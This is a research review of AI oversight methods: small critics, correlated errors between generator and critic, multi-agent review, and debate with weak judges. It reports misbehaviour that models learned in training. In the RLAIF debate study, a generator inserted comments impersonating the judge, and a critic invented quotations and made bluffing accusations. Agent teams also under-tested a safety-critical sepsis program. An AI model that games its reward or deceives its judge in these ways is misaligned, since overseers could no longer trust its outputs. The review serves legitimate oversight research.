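In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used separate models to write, criticize and revise answers on five tasks, including planning meetings and speeding up programs. A critic with only 0.6 billion parameters improved average scores by about 4 to 11 points over revision without a critique. With Qwen models, changing the critic's size, up to 32 billion parameters, changed scores by at most 9 points on any task, while changing the reviser's size changed them by up to 50. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that, in creative writing, a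 larger generator gained more from the same critique.

So a small critic probably does improve a second attempt, but it's less clear that the generator needs a separate critic. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), having a model criticize its own answer before revising it helped in most settings. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of olympiad problems from 44.9% to 47.2%.

### Teaching the generator from useful comments

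Jin and colleagues then trained the generator to do without the critic. One round goes like this:

1. The generator writes several answers to each problem.
2. The small critic comments on each answer, and the generator revises it.
3. A filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is right and the comment is relevant and useful according to a rubric.
4. At each token of the original answer, training moves the generator's probabilities towards those of a fixed copy that has also read the comment.

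The last step is the same on-policy distillation as in self-trained verification, except that the teacher sees a weak model's comment instead of a correct solution, and the student is the generator instead of the critic. Suppose the answer divides by $n$ and the comment is "check the case where $n$ is zero". After reading the comment, the teacher should give a lower probability to dividing without that check. The generator learns to do the same without seeing the comment.

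The filter in step 3 makes the method less useful for oversight, because checking whether the revised answer is right requires ground truth. Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable or too hard for a weak supervisor to provide, but someone who has the ground truth for the filter could also use it to train the generator directly.

The filter also doesn't require the original answer to be wrong. If the generator's answer was correct and stays correct after it reads "make sure each step is justified", the comment passes the first check, and only the rubric can reject it. As with Critique-RL's refinement reward, a correct revision doesn't show that the critic found an error.

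On IFEval, training raised the generator's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%, with no critic at test time. The science results are weaker. Jin and colleagues trained a 4B generator on 129 GPQA questions and tested it on 121 others after each of ten passes through the data. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after the sixth pass, a gain of about five questions, but fell to 39.3% by the last pass, a gain of about one. Reporting the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by their accuracy on the test questions, also makes the method look better than it is.

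The share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 70.3% to 76.9%, but it peaked after the last pass, when average accuracy had almost returned to its starting level. Random guessing would score about 90% on this measure.

### A better answer is not yet oversight

An overseer needs to know whether to trust an answer, but Jin and colleagues do not report how often their small critics recognized a wrong one. A critic can help with a revision while missing most of what is wrong. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a schedule gave one person a 60-minute meeting that should have lasted 75 minutes and put another person's meeting outside the hours when she was free. The 0.6B critic found only the first error, while the 32B critic found both. A capable model might notice the second error while fixing the first, but a person relying on the small critic would not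 have been told about it.

Natural errors by strong models are even harder to catch. When Pandit and colleagues had three models check each other's olympiad solutions, Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, could not identify the errors in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A small critic can also look accurate in tests and still be useless for training. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write Qwen-style reasoning that leads to a given answer, and a critic to tell this reasoning from genuine Qwen reasoning. The first critic was smaller than the generator and learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It scored well on held-out examples, but the generator couldn't learn from its verdicts. Wang concluded that a smaller model can't judge a larger one, and switched to a critic at least as large as the generator.

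That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wang gives no sizes or scores for the failed critic, which judged whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. The small critics in self-trained verification did help a larger generator once trained. The more useful lesson is that the failed critic's good score on held-out examples didn't reveal its shortcuts, presumably because they worked on those examples too.

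Even the larger critic seems to have favoured the appearance of Qwen's style. Another model, GPT-6.1-SOL, gave the traces this critic picked as the best of four an average 0.82 probability of being genuine, compared with 0.66 for real Qwen reasoning. An imitation can't be more genuine than the original, so both models must have been responding partly to surface features.

### The same accuracy with three times as many missed errors

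A critic as capable as the generator can still fail if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a generator gets 20 of 100 problems wrong, and a critic misjudges 20 of the 100 answers. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it misses 20% of the errors, so 4 go unnoticed. If it accepts the same faulty reasoning and misses 60% of the errors, 12 go unnoticed.

| Of 100 answers | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
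|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 16 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 12 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Detection accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

Detection accuracy is the same in both columns, so it can't reveal the difference. The critic that shares the generator's mistakes may even seem better to its users, because it raises half as many false alarms.

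Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases in which two models are both wrong. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

They apply the formula to two models that judge the same false claims, but it also works for a generator's answers and a critic's verdicts. In the example, both error rates are 0.2, so the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Both models are wrong 4% of the time at a correlation of 0, and 12% of the time at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the critic accepts every answer, including all 20 wrong ones, like the repeating critic in the first section, and still has a detection accuracy of 80%.

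The formula also shows two ways to reduce missed errors. Halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers them from 12% to 8%. Halving the critic's error rate to 10% while leaving the correlation at 0.5 has the same effect. A critic that makes different mistakes but more of them may therefore be no improvement.

### How alike models' mistakes are

The simplest way to measure shared mistakes is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

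Some of this agreement may have causes other than similarity between the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing a mistake. A tempting wrong option would also attract models that have little else in common. But for oversight, whether the critic catches a shared mistake matters more than what caused it.

Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Choosing a critic from another company may therefore do little to reduce agreement if both companies' models are very capable.

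Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The formula is

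$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. It is 0 for models with unrelated mistakes and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident answer.

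Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause. If the trend continues, critics will find errors harder to catch as people come to rely on critics more.

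When nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

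These results also suggest when a small supervisor can be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, and the larger models improved most on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This relationship was much weaker, though still statistically significant, after accounting for the two models' difference in accuracy. A smaller model can have knowledge that a larger one lacks. However, the smaller models in this study were not weaker at the tasks on average. They had first been fine-tuned on them and were on average 4 points more accurate than the larger models at the start.

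### Whether a critic from another family helps

Developers often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a critic from another model family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a critic accepted. In the example above, where the generator is 80% accurate, the gain would be 14 percentage points for the critic with independent mistakes and 6 for the critic that shares the generator's mistakes.

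Critics from a different model family than the generator gave the largest gains, and models that checked their own answers gave the smallest. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Self-checking may also bring little gain partly because newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5, so Qwen3 has less to gain from a separate check. When a strong critic is compared across model families, some of the other generators may also be weaker, and their errors are easier to catch.

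*Verification Mirage* (2026) studies critics that share the generator's mistakes, using medical questions about images. The critics were not told which model had written an answer, and the analysis accounted for how lenient each critic was and how easily each generator's errors got past critics in general. Every critic was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself.

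Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about switching model families. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, mostly using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across. With another kind of probe, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across.

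Under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so a modest drop in correlation removes about one percentage point. Some models from other families were also less accurate, which cancelled part of the benefit. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair makes more sense than choosing by family.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Lu and colleagues. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge claims that neither had written. In practice, a critic reads the generator's own argument, and sharing a model family may matter more when the critic would have made the same argument itself.

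*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well reviewers found 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain could have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude. The planted errors were also not mistakes that Claude had made and found convincing, so the experiment may understate the value of an outside reviewer.

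Adding more critics runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Some of these errors are debatable because the ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed. But the result was similar on another task, where the models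 chose the better of two answers.

### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Most of these measurements need ground truth, which is missing where oversight matters most. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and researchers can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

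Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and both models accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check reveals 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the answers don't prove a shared error. The check therefore gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models agreed on were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

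Checking whether a model contradicts itself on a claim and its opposite works worst for models that answer consistently, because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite passes the check. The check also needs claims with a clear opposite, which a long proof or a large program doesn't have as a whole, though some of its individual steps might.

### Agents that review one another's work

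Mutual review can fail even when the reviewers can see the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

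In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts for eight programmers. The teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's capability did not predict how safely its teams behaved.

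The researchers tried having assigned reviewers, the other programmers or the manager approve each part before it counted as finished. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases.

Shared gaps in knowledge can't be the main reason, because a single agent running on the same model did much better. Srinivasan and colleagues instead point to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and leaves the overall result to others. Another model's review of the sepsis task transcripts found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4,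 though this statistical association doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer, the safety lead, responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and within a few points of it on the news task for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The document alone helped somewhat, but it did not lead agents to test the program more often or discover more problems. It seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work, while the safety lead made sure that someone checked the whole.

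## A strong critic advising a weaker judge

A weak judge may do better if a critic as strong as the generator points it to possible errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* without training any of the models. The critic helped the judge considerably in three of five pairings and made almost no difference in the other two.

### With and without a critic

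The generator answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model then read the answer, agreed or disagreed with it, and gave reasons. After further speeches from both, the judge, a weaker model from the same family, decided whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem and answer, whereas in some earlier debate experiments only the debaters could read a key text, so they helped the judge partly by quoting it.

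In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the generator, which always defended the answer it had chosen. Some earlier studies instead assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would be in practice.

The programming problems were 976 contest tasks with hidden tests. The puzzles were the 120 from the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

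Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles right and wrong answers. Write $R_a$ and $R_r$ for the numbers of right answers it accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ for the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac12\left(\frac{2R_a}{2R_a+W_a+R_r}+\frac{2W_r}{2W_r+W_a+R_r}\right)$$

If the generator is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only (0.756 + 0) / 2 = 0.378. The difference matters because hearing only the author's defence tends to make judges accept more answers, correct or not.

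### Results for the five pairings

The percentages in brackets are the share of problems each model solved alone. The gain is the judge's macro-F1 with a critic minus its macro-F1 under consultancy, in points out of 100.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
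| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by getting the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from roughly 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Claude. The judges rejected hardly any more right answers than before. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, the judges would reward wrong answers less often, though the Claude judge would still do so almost half the time.

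A reader of Elasky and colleagues' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge that guesses at random can score higher just by splitting its verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied that for the larger Qwen pairing, random judges with the same acceptance rates would differ by only about 1 point, not 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

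The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either. On code, adding a second author to defend a second answer did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

These results followed a mostly negative study from February 2026, in which Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Faulty test problems partly explain this. The researchers later ran an automated review of BigCodeBench, one of their benchmarks, which flagged 646 of its 1,140 tasks for problems such as tests that contradicted the instructions. Such faults affect debate more than consultancy because a critic can truthfully predict that sound code will fail a broken test. The researchers chose cleaner benchmarks for the new experiments.

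### A critic that judges better than the judge

The critics that helped were the ones that judged answers better than the judge already did. All the critics were better at judging answers than at producing them, so that doesn't alone explain why only some of them helped. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, with the critics' scores calculated from their published rates of right and wrong verdicts.

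| Pairing | Judge, seeing only the answer | Critic | Judge, after the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62 | 74 | 76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 79 | 73 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 75 |

In the first three rows, the judge rose to about the critic's level. In the last two, the critic's assessments were no better than the judge's own. The gpt-oss critic solved more problems than its judge but was apparently worse at judging answers, and it endorsed about half of the generator's wrong answers.

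The table also shows that simply adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well in the three successful pairings, so it's unclear what the judge contributes. A judge is most useful when the critic can't be trusted, but this experiment didn't test that case. Its prompts described a collaborative review in which both sides win if the answer is right and the critic agrees.

### Checking an objection or summarizing it

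The pairings also differed in how the judges handled the critic's argument. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the judges' responses and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Pairing | Answer only | Answer and author's defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
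|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge checked the answer 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% of the time with one. With a critique to read, it mostly summarized the two sides' arguments and chose between them. The margins of error, about 10 to 13 points, are too small to explain the drop, but no person checked the reviewer's classifications behind these figures.

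Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it judges better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's objections. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. A useful test would pair a judge that rarely checks objections with a critic that judges much better than it does.

Even the judges that did check may have relied heavily on the critic, since a response can contain a careful-looking trace and still adopt the critic's conclusion. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because problems that mislead the critic are probably harder, but the researchers suspect that much of the judges' agreement is "rubber stamping".

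The judges in these experiments were all models, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference.

### A useful objection and a wasted one

In one case where the critic helped, the program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number $s$. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes in the branch that starts there, including the node itself. The program reported that no such tree exists only if $s$ was less than $n$ or above the maximum. But the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root, because the root then counts for $n$ and each of the other $n-1$ nodes counts for 1.

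Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, produced a table of ticks and accepted the program. The critic flagged the lower limit as wrong. The judge then derived the limit for itself and tried $n=3$, $s=3$. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, but the program reported a tree with a total of 3. The judge correctly rejected the program, which failed six of ten hidden tests.

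Because the claim here had been narrowed from a whole program to one small input, the critic didn't have to solve the problem and the judge didn't need to be an expert programmer.

The failed case involved the gpt-oss models and a problem about blocking points on a grid. The program started with $m=1$, doubled $m$ while it was less than $n$, and printed $4m$. For $n=0$ it printed 4, but the correct answer is 1 because blocking the origin is enough. The critic identified this input and its correct answer, but wrongly gave the program's output as 0.

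The judge could have resolved the objection by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table showing that the program had a special rule for $n=0$ and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge then dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

A judge can also report errors that don't exist when checking an answer. In another case, the Qwen generator and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for an indexing bug that the previous line already prevented.

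### What later speeches added

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems, and the differences in macro-F1 were not significant. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches flipped 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, but the judge's error rate barely changed.

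Leaving out these speeches saves money. Not counting the original answer, a full debate between Claude models cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single critique and a verdict. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to models that have not been trained to debate, since training might teach them to use rebuttals better.

### How much depends on the judge and its prompt

Part of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing came from a prompt that lowered the judge's score when it had no critic. The prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and construct its own test. With a simpler prompt, the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while its score with a critic barely changed. The gain shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every condition, so neither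 prompt is best for all judges.

The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same debates, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler one. This fits the idea that a critic helps by supplying judgment that the judge lacks. A developer would therefore have to measure the gap again whenever either model changed.

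The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears only the author, in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. But on mathematics, beating consultancy does not always show that debate helped. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with a full debate and 68.2 with consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw just the answer, so the debate may only have undone the harm from the author's defence. The larger Qwen judge did benefit, scoring 69.0 with a debate and 64.1 with just the answer.

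All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The researchers hope that critics can also help with research plans or long projects by breaking them into smaller claims, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't train a generator on the judges' verdicts. Doing so could change the results, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to do so without being right.

### Training against a judge

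In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The researchers found no such relationship for consultants, which were models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

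In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, then favoured the answers and critiques that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, favouring answers that did well with the judge lowered accuracy, but adding a critic largely removed this effect.

Choosing the critiques that the judge found most damaging brought no measurable improvement over ordinary critiques. Rebuttals made the chosen answers more accurate on programming problems and puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the debaters couldn't reason privately before writing, so a small benefit from better critics could have gone unnoticed.

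In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used full reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind to train one Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each answer. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers used the ground truth only to measure the results.

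| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Ground-truth rewards | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the ground truth. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, which is valuable because a developer who has no ground truth can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

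### More accurate objections or more persuasive ones

The critic's reward, however, did not encourage it to be fair. If the critic confirms a correct answer and all eight votes go to the generator, the critic gets 0. If it instead objects to the wording of the problem and sways one vote, it gets 0.125. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it had.

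Training seems to have improved both the critic's objections and its tricks. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had really skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, though these quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes. These observations come from a partly automated reading of the debates, so they don't establish how the share of true objections changed.

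In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge found longer critiques more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded limits of 50 to 150 words, but this left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers impose some such restriction.

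In the other experiment, the judge was weaker because its reasoning was turned off and its response was limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the generator's answer, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

A rebuttal from the generator helped with the weakened judge. The judge stayed more accurate, and the generator's accuracy nearly matched what it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, rebuttals brought no advantage, much as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't detect a false objection alone. However, the generator also began to use capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

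Kenton and colleagues then kept the generator fixed and used known answers to reward critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for its own correct verdicts learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but one rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model therefore learned to recognize errors much more readily than to convince the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge seldom changed its verdict.
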